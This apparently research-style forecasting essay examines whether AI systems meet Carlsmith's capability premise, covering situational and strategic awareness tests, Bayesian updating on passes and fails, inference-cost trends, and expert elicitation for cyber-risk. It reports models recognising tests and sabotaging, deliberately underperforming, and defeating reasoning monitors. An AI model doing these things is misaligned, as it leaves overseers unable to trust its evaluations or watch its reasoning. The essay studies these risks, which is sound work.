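In April 2026, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* introduced a "Stealth and Situational Awareness" capability level. A model reaches this level if it is stealthy and situationally aware enough that, without further safeguards, the company cannot rule out "the model significantly undermining human control". The company must then periodically reassess the remaining risk, including the risk from internal use. If that risk is unacceptable, the company must add safeguards, such as monitoring the model's written reasoning. An exploratory level in the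 previous version had almost the same definition.

Frontier Risk's *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* criticizes this definition as vague and unclear about which tests would show that a model had reached the level. A bigger problem for the capability premise is that the level requires both situational awareness and stealth, so a model with excellent situational awareness and poor stealth stays below it. Gemini 3.7 Flash was stronger than Gemini 3.1 Pro on situational awareness but only about as good on stealth, and it did not reach the level. We therefore can't count "level not reached" as a failed test of situational awareness, let alone of strategic awareness.

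An easy test of self-knowledge may work well for a developer making an inability argument if nearly every dangerous model would pass it, because a fail is then good evidence that a model isn't dangerous. The same test may be almost useless to a forecaster who wants to know whether an APS system already exists. The forecaster needs a test that few models would pass without strategic awareness, so that a pass is good evidence of that awareness.

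### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness has become a regular topic in developers' safety publications. Google DeepMind says that Gemini 3.7 Flash can correctly tell when it is in a testing environment but cannot get past the restrictions there. Zvi's *Gemini 4 Argon* describes evaluation awareness as much higher in Gemini 4 Argon, a stronger model from later in 2026, and finds mixed evidence on how much it affects the results. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) discusses evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance even in its assessment of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. A model that recognised a test of dangerous knowledge could give wrong answers on purpose.

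A commenter on *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies* cites its finding that models sometimes act more safely when they recognise a test and sometimes less safely. In one of the less safe cases, a model concluded that it was being tested on its ability to deceive and ought to pass. The commenter adds that removing phrases such as "a powerful agentic AI" and "sandboxed environment" from the scenarios reduced sabotage. If a few words can change the result, a test using one version of a scenario is weak evidence of what the model would do elsewhere.

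Evaluation awareness is evidence that a model has an accurate picture of its circumstances, but it also makes other results harder to interpret. An agent may change its own settings in Max Tokens because the task looks like a puzzle with a hidden solution, yet it might never think of doing so in ordinary work. The result would still show that the agent can make such a plan, but it would be weak evidence of how often it does.

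### From self-knowledge to planning with a model of power

Situational-awareness tests mostly measure the kind of knowledge a new employee has when she knows her title, her employer and whether her manager is watching. Strategic awareness also requires her to understand what she could do if she controlled the budget, and to use that understanding in her plans. She may know her title and employer without understanding this, or she may understand it fully and never consider it when she decides what to do.

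TakeoverBench defines situational awareness to include some facts about power, such as where a model's servers are and who has administrative access to them. But a model can identify who is able to turn it off without being able to predict what would happen if it tried to prevent that. One of SAD's seven categories is "influence", which sounds closer to the premise, but a model's overall score does not show how well it did in that category.

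The next table compares the tests with other evidence about the same systems.

| Evidence | Knowing facts about oneself | Predicting what more power would bring | Planning with that prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAD-mini score | Yes | Hardly | No |
| Recognising a test | Yes | No | No |
| Google DeepMind's challenges | Yes | Only for small changes to the agent's own set-up | Yes, for those changes |
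| Answering questions about power | Not necessarily | Yes | No |
| Completing a long attack on a network | A little | Yes, for access to computers | Yes, for that access |

Carlsmith's rough test for strategic awareness, which includes questions about computing power and being turned off, belongs in the fourth row. The leading chatbots can discuss these questions at length, and their answers are probably not much worse than most people's, since developers train them on enormous amounts of text about politics, business and AI. This part of the condition is therefore probably the easiest to meet. Most of the remaining doubt is about whether the systems use this knowledge when they plan.

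Google DeepMind's challenges provide some evidence about strategic awareness. An agent that solves Max Tokens has worked out that changing a setting would let it produce more text, and has changed it for that reason. This is a very small example of gaining an ability because of what it makes possible. Carlsmith's definition of strategic awareness is much broader, since it includes power over people. An agent could be excellent at editing its own settings but unable to predict how an organisation would respond if it refused to be turned off.

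The hacking results may be more informative than any situational-awareness test. An agent that completes a 32-step attack takes over one computer because controlling it helps the agent reach the next. The agent must plan using an accurate model of what one kind of power makes possible. However, the simulated networks had no defenders, so the agent did not have to predict how people would react to the attack.

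Argon's reasoning sometimes includes predictions of how people will react. Zvi quotes its reasoning about a compiler hijack, which means tampering with the software that turns source code into working programs. The reasoning includes the prediction "I will become a famous example of a deceptive AI in a research paper" and an instruction not to go ahead. This is one line from one model, and we can't tell from the line alone whether the prediction caused the decision.

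Reading a model's reasoning could provide more evidence of this kind. Google DeepMind found that 99.85% of Gemini 3 Pro's reasoning transcripts appeared informative about the model's output. But a generally informative transcript can still omit the most important consideration. Zvi also reports that Argon can often defeat monitoring of its reasoning when it has a motive to.

A more direct test would vary whether gaining power helps the agent and check whether its plan changes accordingly. Suppose an agent in a simulated company can ask for more computing power, which would let it finish its task sooner in half of the runs and make no difference in the rest. If the agent asks in 80% of the runs where it helps and 10% of those where it doesn't, it is probably using a model of what computing power does. If it asks in 80% of both, it may just have a habit of asking. To cover Carlsmith's definition,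 other versions of the test would have to involve people, such as a manager who can grant permissions or cancel the project.

### Converting a pass or a fail

Suppose a system already meets the capability and planning conditions, and a forecaster gives a 90% probability that it is also strategically aware. The system then takes a situational-awareness test. The forecaster thinks a strategically aware system would pass 95% of the time, and one without strategic awareness would pass 60% of the time. All these numbers are illustrative.

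A probability of 90% is odds of 9 to 1. For a pass, the likelihood ratio is 95% ÷ 60% = 1.58, which raises the odds to 14.25 to 1, or about 93%. For a fail, the ratio is 5% ÷ 40% = 0.125, which lowers the odds to 1.125 to 1, or about 53%.

A pass therefore raises the probability by three points, and a fail lowers it by 37. The changes are unequal because the forecaster already expected a pass, not because the method is biased. The probability of a pass was 90% × 95% + 10% × 60% = 91.5%, so the large drop had only an 8.5% chance. Weighted by these chances, the two possible updated probabilities average to the original 90%.

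The estimate that 60% of systems without strategic awareness would pass is the most important input and the hardest to defend. It is this high because a system can learn what it is without learning to plan with a model of power. A pass should raise a forecaster's probability of strategic awareness to only 90.5% if they set this estimate at 90%, but to 98% if they set it at 20%. Published test scores can't settle which estimate is right, because nobody has an independent way of telling which tested models are strategically aware.

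The tests in the next table have different pass rates, and the forecaster starts from 90% each time.

| Illustrative test | Passes if strategically aware | Passes if not | Probability after a pass | Probability after a fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Situational-awareness test above | 95% | 60% | 93% | 53% |
| Saturated questionnaire | 99% | 97% | 90% | 75% |
| Hard test of planning with a model of power | 50% | 5% | 99% | 83% |

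Nearly every current model passes a saturated test. A model without strategic awareness is almost as likely to pass as one with it, so the likelihood ratio is close to one and a pass barely changes the probability. In theory, a fail would lower the probability to 75%, but the forecaster expects a fail only 1.2% of the time, and a result that rare may well come from a fault in the testing software. The forecaster should check for a fault before revising the probability.

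Models do not score 100% on SAD-mini, but nearly all of them pass if the pass mark is low. If the mark were 80%, Claude Opus 4.5 would be the only model in the table to pass. A pass would then be rarer but not necessarily better evidence of strategic awareness, because the extra questions a model has to get right are still about itself.

The hard test is much more useful, even though a strategically aware system would fail it half the time. A pass leaves only a 1% chance that the system is not strategically aware, and a fail lowers the probability of strategic awareness by seven points. The simulated company with the optional computing power might work as a hard test if its scenario were difficult enough.

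Running more tests of the same kind doesn't solve the problem. If a system passed three situational-awareness tests and we applied the likelihood ratio of 1.58 once for each pass, the probability would rise to 97%. But a system that knows it is an AI, knows who built it and can spot an evaluation may do well on all three tests for the same reason. If the first pass made the other two certain, the probability should stay at 93%. The true figure is between the two, and probably nearer 93% for tests as similar as SAD and a check for evaluation awareness.

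### Why a fail may be misleading

The drop to 53% assumes that the system tried to pass and had a fair chance of passing. Either assumption can be wrong, and the effect depends on which one is.

Suppose the forecaster thinks 20% of strategically aware systems would recognise the test and fail it on purpose, and that systems without strategic awareness would never do this. A strategically aware system then passes 95% × 80% = 76% of the time. Suppose instead that in 20% of tests the evaluators use such poor prompts or tools that any system would fail. That lowers the pass rate to 76% for strategically aware systems and to 48% for the others.

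| Possible cause of a misleading fail | Probability after a pass | Probability after a fail |
|---|---|---|
| None | 93% | 53% |
| 20% of strategically aware systems fail on purpose | 92% | 84% |
| Poor prompts or tools make 20% of all tests impossible to pass | 93% | 81% |

A modest chance of either poor prompting or deliberate failure removes most of the evidence that a fail would otherwise provide. Poor prompting does not weaken the evidence from a pass, because it reduces the pass rates of systems with and without strategic awareness by the same proportion. Deliberate failure weakens that evidence slightly. If more than 37% of strategically aware systems failed on purpose, they would pass less often than systems without strategic awareness, and a fail would raise the probability of strategic awareness above 90%.

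The chance of deliberate failure is hard to estimate. Astra underperformed when told to, which doesn't show how often a model would do so unprompted. A model also needs a reason to fail. It may have one if it expects a high score to bring tighter restrictions, but working that out would require some strategic awareness. Zvi adds that Argon performs worse on hard tasks when it defeats monitoring of its reasoning. A model that tried to hide its intentions during a difficult test might therefore get a low score even if it wasn't trying to fail.

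Poor prompts and tools are a more ordinary, and probably more common, explanation for a failed test. Google DeepMind ran its challenges with software that encourages the agent to reason step by step and reflect on its progress, which should reduce the problem. But a failure still describes the model and its tools on the day of the test, and the early failures on Max Tokens were out of date within about three months.

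Evaluators can make a failed test more convincing by giving the system a strong reason to succeed, trying many prompts, comparing its score with its performance on similar work that doesn't look like a test, and checking whether it fails questions that weaker models get right. A model that can carry out a long network attack but apparently doesn't know that it is an AI is more likely to have underperformed on the test than to lack this knowledge.

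### Why the estimate should assume advanced capability

The 90% is the probability of strategic awareness *given* that the system has advanced capability and plans. The probability for AI systems in general would be lower, and using it in the capability premise would make the result too low. Suppose a leading system has a 40% chance of meeting the capability and planning conditions, a 90% chance of being strategically aware if it meets them, and a 50% chance if it doesn't. Its overall chance of being strategically aware is 40% × 90% + 60% × 50% = 66%. Multiplying 40% by 66% would give a 26% chance that it meets all three conditions, but the correct figure is 40% × 90% = 36%.

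The two figures differ because strategic awareness and advanced capability tend to go together, though how closely depends on the task. A system that outperformed the best humans at strategy in business or politics would almost have to understand what power brings, since that is much of what strategy is about. A hacking agent already needs part of this understanding to plan around access to computers. Persuasion requires a good model of people, but an agent can change someone's mind in a short conversation without considering what it could gain from influence over them. Research requires the least strategic awareness, since a system could prove theorems or design molecules better than any human without representing governments, companies or the possibility of being shut down.

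The forecaster can combine these cases with a weighted average. Suppose that, if a system has advanced capability, there is a 40% chance that its strongest task is hacking, a 30% chance that it is persuasion and a 30% chance that it is research. If the probabilities of strategic awareness in the three cases are 95%, 90% and 85%, the overall probability is 40% × 95% + 30% × 90% + 30% × 85% = 90.5%. The research figure is still high because the systems that now come closest to doing research are mostly general language models, which learn a good deal about power from their training text. The probability should be close to zero for a specialised program trained only on protein structures.

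A lower starting figure is defensible because most of the evidence that systems plan with a model of power comes from narrow settings, such as a network or the agent's own configuration. Someone who thinks today's agents follow instructions step by step and rarely consider anything beyond the immediate task might give 70%. With the same test, a pass would raise that to 79% and a fail would lower it to 23%. The pass adds nine points instead of three because the starting probability is lower. A forecaster's view of how agents plan therefore affects the result much more than whether the best SAD-mini score is 79% or 85%.

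The test result should also come from the system whose capability is in question. Claude Mythos Preview and Astra are the strongest candidates for advanced hacking capability, while Google DeepMind's challenges have produced results for Gemini models, and the best SAD-mini score belongs to a model released in November 2025. A forecaster can reasonably assume that the leading models are similar in this respect, since their developers use similar methods and much of the same public text, but should treat a pass by one model as somewhat weaker evidence about another.

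For a later deadline, the forecaster has to estimate instead whether anyone will be *able* to build an advanced planner that is strategically aware. If one capable system lacks strategic awareness, developers can train its successor on broader material or connect its planning to a more general model of the world. A company might also deliberately keep its research system ignorant of people and institutions. That would justify lowering the probabilities of the later premises about incentives and deployed systems, but not of the capability premise, because the company could have built a strategically aware system.

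The conditional probability should therefore rise with the deadline. A forecaster who gives 90% for an existing system might give 97% for 2040 and 99% for 2070. If the existing system convincingly failed a test today, the forecaster could cut its figure to 53% and reasonably change the other two by only a few points, because the failure would mostly show that strategic awareness will arrive later than advanced capability. To lower the 2070 figure substantially, evidence would have to show that highly capable planners keep failing to use what they know about power even after developers have tried for years to make them use it.

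## Using cost per task to judge financial feasibility

The capability premise is true only if someone can afford to build a capable, strategically aware planner. There are many published figures on what AI work costs, but a price that a government could easily pay could ruin a small business. A forecaster therefore has to decide who must be able to pay, and for what, before using these figures.

### Three readings of "financially feasible"

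"Financial feasibility" could mean that some well-funded organisation can pay to build and run the system. It could also mean that running the system costs less than paying people to do the same work, or that the system is cheap enough for wide use.

The wording of Carlsmith's premises supports judging financial feasibility by what a well-funded organisation can pay. The first premise concerns whether it is financially feasible "to build" the systems, while the second concerns strong incentives "to build and deploy" them. Undercutting human wages and selling to millions of customers are reasons to deploy a system, so they belong under the second premise. If we required wide use in the first premise and kept Carlsmith's 80% for the second, we would count the same obstacle twice. The weak and middle versions of the first premise require only that one organisation can pay, while the strong version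 also requires the system to undercut human workers.

Suppose an agent costs $24,000 for each eight-hour software task it completes, and a person would charge $800. The agent costs 30 times as much as the person, so it is too expensive to replace them. But a laboratory that can fund a $10 billion training run could probably afford the $240 million needed for 10,000 such tasks, which is about 40 years of full-time work for one person.

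The first reading also depends on how many times the system must do its task to gain significant power. Ten working attacks on important software at $1 million each would cost $10 million, while ten million persuasive conversations at $1,000 each would cost $10 billion.

Evidence about wide use can be mistaken for evidence about the premise. According to IMD's *AI keeps getting cheaper*, Uber used up its 2026 AI budget in four months after 5,000 engineers adopted a coding agent that cost $500 to $2,000 per user per month. This is evidence of demand and of how far a company can stretch its budget, but not of whether a leading laboratory can afford to build an APS system.

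### Cost per success

METR (2026), in a review of ways to measure agents' abilities, describes a measure by Erol and colleagues called cost-of-pass, which is the cost of one attempt divided by the probability that it succeeds. Somebody also has to check the result, so the fuller formula is:

cost per success = (attempt cost + checking cost) ÷ success rate

If a person does an eight-hour task for $100 an hour, the task costs $800. If an agent costs $150 per attempt, checking each attempt costs $50, and half of the attempts succeed, the average cost per success is $200 ÷ 0.5 = $400. The agent would cost as much as the person if its success rate fell to 25%.

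This assumes that attempts are independent, which they are not. Suppose the agent repeats GPT-5's rough pattern near its horizon, so it always succeeds on a third of tasks, always fails on a third, and has an even chance at each attempt on the rest. Its success rate is still 50%, but no number of attempts will complete a third of the tasks, so the buyer eventually has to give up and pay a person $800. Giving up after one failure costs an average of $600 per task, and giving up after three costs $683. Either policy costs less than using people alone, but people still do many of the tasks, so neither achieves the near-full automation that the middle version requires.

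Undetected mistakes add to the cost. When Malo and colleagues compare building software with buying it, they include maintenance and the expected cost of failure. If checkers in the $400 example miss one in ten of the agent's failures, one faulty result gets through for every ten correct ones. If each faulty result does $4,000 of damage, the cost per correct result rises by $400 and the agent's advantage disappears, unless people make similar mistakes.

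### From a cost gap to a delay

If the cost of a given ability falls by a steady factor each year, the wait until it matches the human price is:

years to parity = log(cost gap) ÷ log(yearly factor)

The agent that is 30 times too expensive reaches cost parity after 2.1 years if costs fall fivefold a year, and after 1.5 years if they fall tenfold. A gap ten times as large adds only 1.4 years at the slower rate and one year at the faster rate.

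The formula applies to the whole cost of an attempt, but falling model prices reduce only part of it. If checking each attempt takes $400 of a person's time and half of the attempts succeed, checking alone costs $800 per success. Even if the model were free, the agent could not undercut the person in the example without a higher success rate or cheaper checking.

### How fast prices have fallen

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, calculated what it cost to run language models on three benchmarks between April 2024 and November 2025. They multiplied archived prices by the number of tokens (pieces of text) each model processed. They then estimated how the cost of reaching a given score changed over time, leaving out any model that an earlier one had beaten on both price and score.

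The cost of reaching a given score fell about fivefold a year on difficult science questions and twelvefold on contest mathematics. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, the central estimate was a 4.7-fold fall, but it came from only 13 data points, and the 90% interval runs from a 32-fold fall to a rise of almost half. The evidence is therefore weakest for software, which matters most to a forecaster because it is the closest of the three to the agentic work in the premise. The rate also varied with the level of performance. On the science questions, the cost of the highest scores fell 31-fold a year, while the cost of the lowest fell only 1.7-fold.

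Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, found a much slower decline. Using 21,024 posted prices and a capability scale estimated from benchmark scores, Zhu estimated that the price per token at constant capability fell about 40% a year from January 2025 to July 2026 (95% interval 10% to 59%). Half of the decline came in two months, when new models entered the market, and Zhu's price index did not fall between January and July 2026.

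The price per completed task would be more useful than the price per token, because a model with cheap tokens can still be expensive if it needs many of them. Zhu's first version, from August 2026, reported a result for the price per task, but the November revision withdrew it. Two of the revision's three estimates point to a rise and one to a fall, and all three intervals include no change. The main problem is that the token counts come from a single measurement in summer 2026, which Zhu had to apply to every earlier month. Failing to establish a decline is therefore not evidence that prices stayed the same.

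The two studies disagree partly because Gundlach and colleagues track the cheapest ways to reach a score, while Zhu's index covers the whole range of models on sale. Someone who needs a particular job done will choose the cheapest system that can do it, so Gundlach and colleagues' approach suits the premise better. However, Zhu reports that even prices at the cheapest edge of the market fell more slowly in these data than other studies suggest.

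Zhu also cites Emberson and Roodman, who estimate that the cost of reaching a given level of performance has fallen much faster, by about thirteenfold a year since 2023. Their estimate uses the cheapest combination of model, reasoning setting and token budget. Zhu's task data include only 14 of the 87 models on Emberson and Roodman's cost frontier, so Zhu can't use the data to test this figure.

The next table applies each rate to the 30-fold gap, assuming the whole cost falls at that rate. Using Zhu's figure also requires assuming that the number of tokens per task stays the same.

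| Evidence | Yearly fall in price | Wait to close a 30-fold gap |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues, science questions | 5.3-fold (2.4 to 11.5) | 2.0 years (1.4 to 3.8) |
| Gundlach and colleagues, mathematics | 11.7-fold (5.3 to 25.9) | 1.4 years (1.0 to 2.1) |
| Gundlach and colleagues, software | 4.7-fold (0.7 to 32) | 2.2 years (1.0 to never) |
| Emberson and Roodman | 13-fold | 1.3 years |
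| Zhu, price per token | 1.7-fold (1.1 to 2.4) | 6.7 years (3.8 to 31) |

These are all prices, which sellers can change without changing the technology. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Stop Competing on Smarts and Start Competing on Price* reports that OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna, its cheapest model, by 80% in the summer of 2026. Gundlach and colleagues tried to remove the effects of competition and cheaper hardware, and attributed a price fall of about threefold per year to better algorithms. At that rate, the 30-fold gap would take 3.1 years to close. A developer's own costs matter more for the premise than its list prices, and those costs could be higher or lower than the prices.

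### What the newest abilities cost

Gundlach and colleagues also found that running the best available model on these benchmarks became 3 to 18 times more expensive each year. This can happen even as prices fall, because the best models are larger and reason at greater length to reach scores that no earlier model could.

In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (December 2025), Toby Ord found signs of the same pattern in METR's time horizons. He used a METR chart of time horizon against spending to calculate each agent's "hourly" cost, which is the cost of attempting a task at the agent's 50% horizon divided by the hours a person would need for it. Human engineers cost $120 an hour on the same chart.

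Each agent cost much less than that at its cheapest task length, from $0.40 an hour for Grok 4 to $40 for OpenAI's o3. Longer tasks cost far more per hour. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 on two-hour tasks, while o3 cost $350 an hour at its horizon of an hour and a half. An agent fails half of the tasks at its horizon, so o3's cost per success there was about $700 per human hour, excluding the cost of checking its work.

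Ord concluded that hourly costs were probably rising as horizons grew and that practical use would fall further behind METR's trend, but he called the evidence moderate. The chart covers few models, and METR seems to have estimated the prices for OpenAI's models, so their true costs could be several times lower.

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) mainly responds to a companion essay by Ord, but it also discusses this one. It accepts that a new ability can be expensive at first. However, Ord's analysis includes only models that were among the best available at release, so it can't show how far the cost of the same ability later fell. In April 2025, o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to score 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. By December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million for the same score. Its tokens were more expensive, so the cost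 fell only about threefold in eight months, or roughly fivefold a year. Epoch AI roughly estimates that costs fall five- to tenfold a year overall.

Epoch AI also gives reasons why the fall in cost might slow. Models below some size may never be good general agents, and small models trained to imitate larger ones seem more brittle. These small models also tend to do especially well on benchmarks, so the cost measured on benchmarks may be falling faster than the cost of real work.

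Ord and Epoch AI can both be right, because Ord describes the price of a new ability and Epoch AI describes how that price changes afterwards. Suppose that abilities first appearing at the end of 2026 cost as much as human labour, that the starting price of new abilities triples each year relative to wages, and that the price of any existing ability falls fivefold a year. An ability that first appears at the end of 2030 would cost 81 times the human price and reach parity 2.7 years later, in September 2033. For each year later that an ability appears, the wait grows by about eight months. Practical use would lag further and further behind first appearance, as Ord expects, but every ability would still become affordable.

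Requiring an AI system to cost no more than human wages may also be too strict a test of what buyers would pay. A participant in *The scaling sequence discussion thread with Toby Ord* doubts that a task twice as long is worth exactly twice as much. A company might pay well above the usual hourly rate to have a whole project finished in a day. That would strengthen the incentive to deploy an expensive system, which bears on the second premise.

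### When more money does not help

Agents that work but cost too much may be rare. Cunningham (2026) argues in *Expenditure on Agents* that agents can mostly either do a task more cheaply than people or not do it at all. The paper is a short draft note by a METR researcher, and its claim seems to conflict with Ord's figures for o3, though those may be too high.

An experiment in METR's *Expenditure horizon* (2026) supports the idea for one kind of research. It used the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. METR put the human cost of each 1% improvement at very roughly $2,500, based on two interviews with contributors and an AI model's estimates. It then ran agents on the same problem and looked for the budget above which people would achieve more than agents for the same money. METR capped spending at $10,000 per run, according to The Decoder's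 *METR introduces a new metric*.

These budgets ranged from zero to about $3,000. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 improved the training time by about 1% and 1.5% before levelling off. METR thinks a more efficient set-up would have cut the costs considerably without making the largest improvement much bigger. The agents had run out of good ideas, and a larger budget would not have changed that. The Decoder notes that the experiment left out the newest models, such as Claude Opus 5.

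In the same experiment, computing power for experiments made up 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs, so counting only tokens can leave out most of the cost. If tokens account for the rest, a tenfold fall in token prices would reduce the total by only 9% to 27%.

The faster an agent's success rate falls with task length, the less price cuts help with longer tasks. *Agent economics*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, uses Ord's original half-life model, which assumes a constant risk of failure. If an agent has a half-life of 12 hours and each attempt costs $10 per hour of task length, compared with $100 for a person, the agent is cheaper per success on tasks of up to 40 hours, ignoring the cost of checking its work. Cutting the agent's price tenfold would raise that limit only to 80 hours, the same as doubling its half-life.

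But if METR's much flatter curve for Claude Opus 4.6 continued far beyond its longest tasks, the same price cut would raise the limit from roughly 500 hours to more than 25,000. The two assumptions give such different limits that we can't say whether cheaper models would make very long projects economical.

A forecaster should ask whether a larger budget would have turned a failure into a success. If so, the failure is evidence about cost. If performance had already levelled off, the failure is evidence about advanced capability, and also lowering the estimate for cost would count the failure twice.

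### Horizons without a stated budget

Time horizons don't show this distinction because they are usually reported without a dollar cost. METR limits the tokens and time its agents can use, but its tracker doesn't give a budget in dollars. According to Ord, METR often spends more than a model needs to reach its best performance, so dividing total spending by the number of successes would overstate the cost of reaching a given horizon.

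A lower budget can shorten an agent's time horizon considerably. On Ord's figures, GPT-5 had a two-hour horizon at $120 an hour but only a 45-minute horizon at $13 an hour. Limiting the agent to about a ninth of the human wage therefore removes 1.4 doublings, or nearly six months of progress if the horizon doubles every four months. METR acknowledges that a time horizon does not fully specify a budget. It thinks this matters little when performance levels off well below the cost of human labour, but becomes important when the agent is still improving at that cost.

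AISI limited agents to 2.5 million tokens because they otherwise succeeded too often for it to calculate a horizon, according to an AISI publication quoted in METR's review of ways to measure ability. On the first reading of "financially feasible", the relevant horizon is the one under a generous budget, because a well-funded organisation could afford to remove the limit. To compare agents with human workers, the forecaster needs the horizon at a price below human wages. In either case, the forecaster should record the budget alongside the horizon.

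### When cost changes the probability

The next table uses the illustrative forecast with a ten-year median and an 85% eventual probability for when a well-funded organisation can first build an APS system. It assumes that running the system at that point costs 30 times as much as paying people to do the same work.

| What the forecaster requires | By end of 2030 | By end of 2040 | By end of 2070 |
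|---|---|---|---|
| Some organisation can pay | 13% | 55% | 81% |
| Cheaper than people, prices fall tenfold a year | 5% | 51% | 80% |
| Cheaper than people, prices fall fivefold a year | 3% | 49% | 80% |
| Cheaper than people, prices fall 40% a year | 0% | 31% | 79% |

The choice of reading matters more than most test results would for 2030, but it hardly matters for 2070, even at the slowest rate of price decline. If prices fell fivefold a year, a system that cost a million times too much would reach cost parity in under nine years.

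Cost evidence changes the eventual probability only if it suggests that costs will stop falling while they are still too high for anyone to pay. On the first reading, the most likely obstacle is the cost of training, because a developer has to pay all of it before the system does any work. Suppose training an APS system would cost $10 trillion today and that cost falls threefold a year. It would fall to $10 billion in 6.3 years, so the high cost would only delay the system. If the cost stopped falling at $1 trillion, no company could pay it, though a group of governments might.

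A forecaster who gives such a permanent barrier a 3% chance, assuming the system is otherwise possible, should multiply the probability for every deadline by 97%. The 85% forecast above doesn't need this adjustment, because its 15% for "never" already includes the chance that cost is a permanent barrier.

If a system already exists, the probability that it is affordable on the first reading should be close to 100%, since somebody has paid for it. The main exception is a task that confers power only at a huge scale. For example, a laboratory that can pay for a few thousand persuasive conversations may not be able to pay for a hundred million.

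## Asking experts and forecasters to do the conversion

Every conversion so far has required guessing a number that no test supplies, such as the chance that a system with a given horizon can do the real job. A forecaster can instead show people the test results and ask them for the probability. This is called expert elicitation when the forecaster follows a fixed procedure for asking the questions and combining the answers. Experts can draw on knowledge that no formula includes, but they may disagree about what a test shows.

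### Five hacking tasks and one attack step

Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, tried this with a scenario in which criminals trick their way into a large US company's systems, install malware and steal data or money. The experts judged a single step, the group's chance of creating and deploying the malware. Professional forecasters had estimated that chance at 25% without AI.

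The test results came from Cybench, a set of 40 hacking exercises with the fastest human team's solving time for each. Murray and colleagues picked five exercises of increasing difficulty. For each, they asked the experts how likely the criminals would be to succeed if that exercise was the hardest the criminals' AI model could solve. The experts had seven and a half minutes to read about the exercise and write an estimate, five minutes to discuss it, and two and a half minutes to revise. The procedure follows the IDEA protocol (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate), which uses discussion to clear up misunderstandings and share evidence, not to reach agreement.

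Of 20 people invited, 11 accepted and seven finished. Murray and colleagues excluded two who had misread the question, which left five complete sets of answers. The experts worked in two groups, and their revised estimates were as follows.

| Hardest task the AI can solve, by fastest human time | Group A (three experts) | Group B (two experts) |
|---|---|---|
| 7 minutes | 28% | 25.5% |
| 42 minutes | 35–45% | 27–28% |
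| 2 hours 3 minutes | 32–45% | 30% |
| 4 hours 4 minutes | 55–60% | 33% |
| 5 hours 30 minutes | 70–75% | 38% |

Pooling the groups, Murray and colleagues report that criminals would have a 30–35% chance of success with the models of the time and a 40–65% chance with a model that could solve the hardest tasks. The experts' five final estimates for the hardest task average 58%, but each is at least 12 points from that average. Group A thought such a model would multiply the criminals' odds of success by seven to nine, while Group B thought it would less than double them.

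Group A reasoned that many criminal groups have limited skills, so a model that solves hard technical problems would help them a great deal. Group B argued that an exercise isolates one well-defined problem, while real malware involves many connected ones, and that few criminals know how to use a model well. Even people who know the field did not settle the familiar dispute over how well test tasks represent real work. The members of each group talked only to one another and reached similar answers, so the five answers are closer to two independent opinions than to five.

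Some of the pilot's faults are easy to fix. The experts saw the tasks in order of difficulty, and some felt pressure to raise their estimate with each task. They also disagreed on whether "can solve" meant solving a task once or solving it reliably. A new version would need harder tasks, since Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-6 Astra have carried out much longer attacks.

### From one step to a whole scenario

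*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett et al., December 2025) extended the approach to every number in a scenario, including how many attackers there are, how often they try, whether each step succeeds and how much damage follows. For each one, experts consider about five levels of AI capability, each marked by one benchmark task. "Can solve" now means succeeding more than nine times in ten. The experts give a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lies between them. A computer then repeatedly draws values from these ranges to produce a distribution for the total risk.

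Each draw takes all its values from the same expert, a method worth copying. Suppose one expert gives 90% to each of two conditions and another gives 30% to each. Multiplying each expert's own numbers gives 81% and 9%, which average 45%. Averaging the experts' numbers for each condition first and then multiplying gives 60% × 60% = 36%, which doesn't account for the same expert being optimistic about both conditions.

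The method is slow, and one scenario can take up to a month of part-time work. The companion study, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), required 50 estimates from each of nine experts for a single ransomware scenario, covering ten parameters at five levels.

### Who counts as an expert

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop where 22 specialists discussed whom to ask for estimates. The participants thought that meaningful estimates require people who know both the subject and how AI systems work in practice, and that very few people know both. Superforecasters can match specialists on some questions, but it is unclear whether they can judge how much a particular AI ability adds to one step of a cyberattack.

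Simulating experts with AI systems is cheaper than recruiting people. For the December 2025 method, Murray and colleagues had a language model play five cybersecurity experts with different backgrounds and averaged the answers. The estimates rose with task difficulty and changed by no more than 3.6 percentage points when the model worked from a different benchmark of similar abilities. These results suggest that the estimates are consistent, but they don't test whether the estimates are accurate. The simulated experts also agreed closely with one of the pilot's two human groups, but this is weak evidence of accuracy because the other group disagreed so strongly.

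AI systems have become good at general forecasting. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* describes results on its benchmark of real-world questions as more consistent with AI matching superforecasters than with AI beating them. But Jackson and colleagues note that such benchmarks have not covered the technical questions that matter most for AI risk. They also warn of circularity, because the estimator is the same sort of system as the one being assessed, and its answers may become biased as it grows more aware of how people use them.

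That worry is especially serious for the capability premise, because a strategically aware system could work out that a high estimate might bring tighter restrictions on systems like itself. AI estimators are useful for spotting inconsistent answers, but five personas of one model should not count as five more experts.

### Adapting the method to the capability premise

The cyber studies measure how much AI helps human criminals, but the capability premise is about what a system can do largely by itself, so experts need a different question. For the middle version, researchers might ask them, "If this is the hardest project a system can reliably complete, how likely is it that the system almost fully automates hacking at or above the level of the best humans?" Further questions would cover planning, strategic awareness and cost, each assuming that the earlier conditions hold.

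Experts would have no equivalent of the 25% baseline, so they would have to start from their own prior estimates. Murray and colleagues acknowledge the same problem for scenarios in which humans lose control of AI, which have no "without AI" case to start from. One series of hacking tasks would also not be enough, because a system could meet the capability condition through persuasion or research instead.

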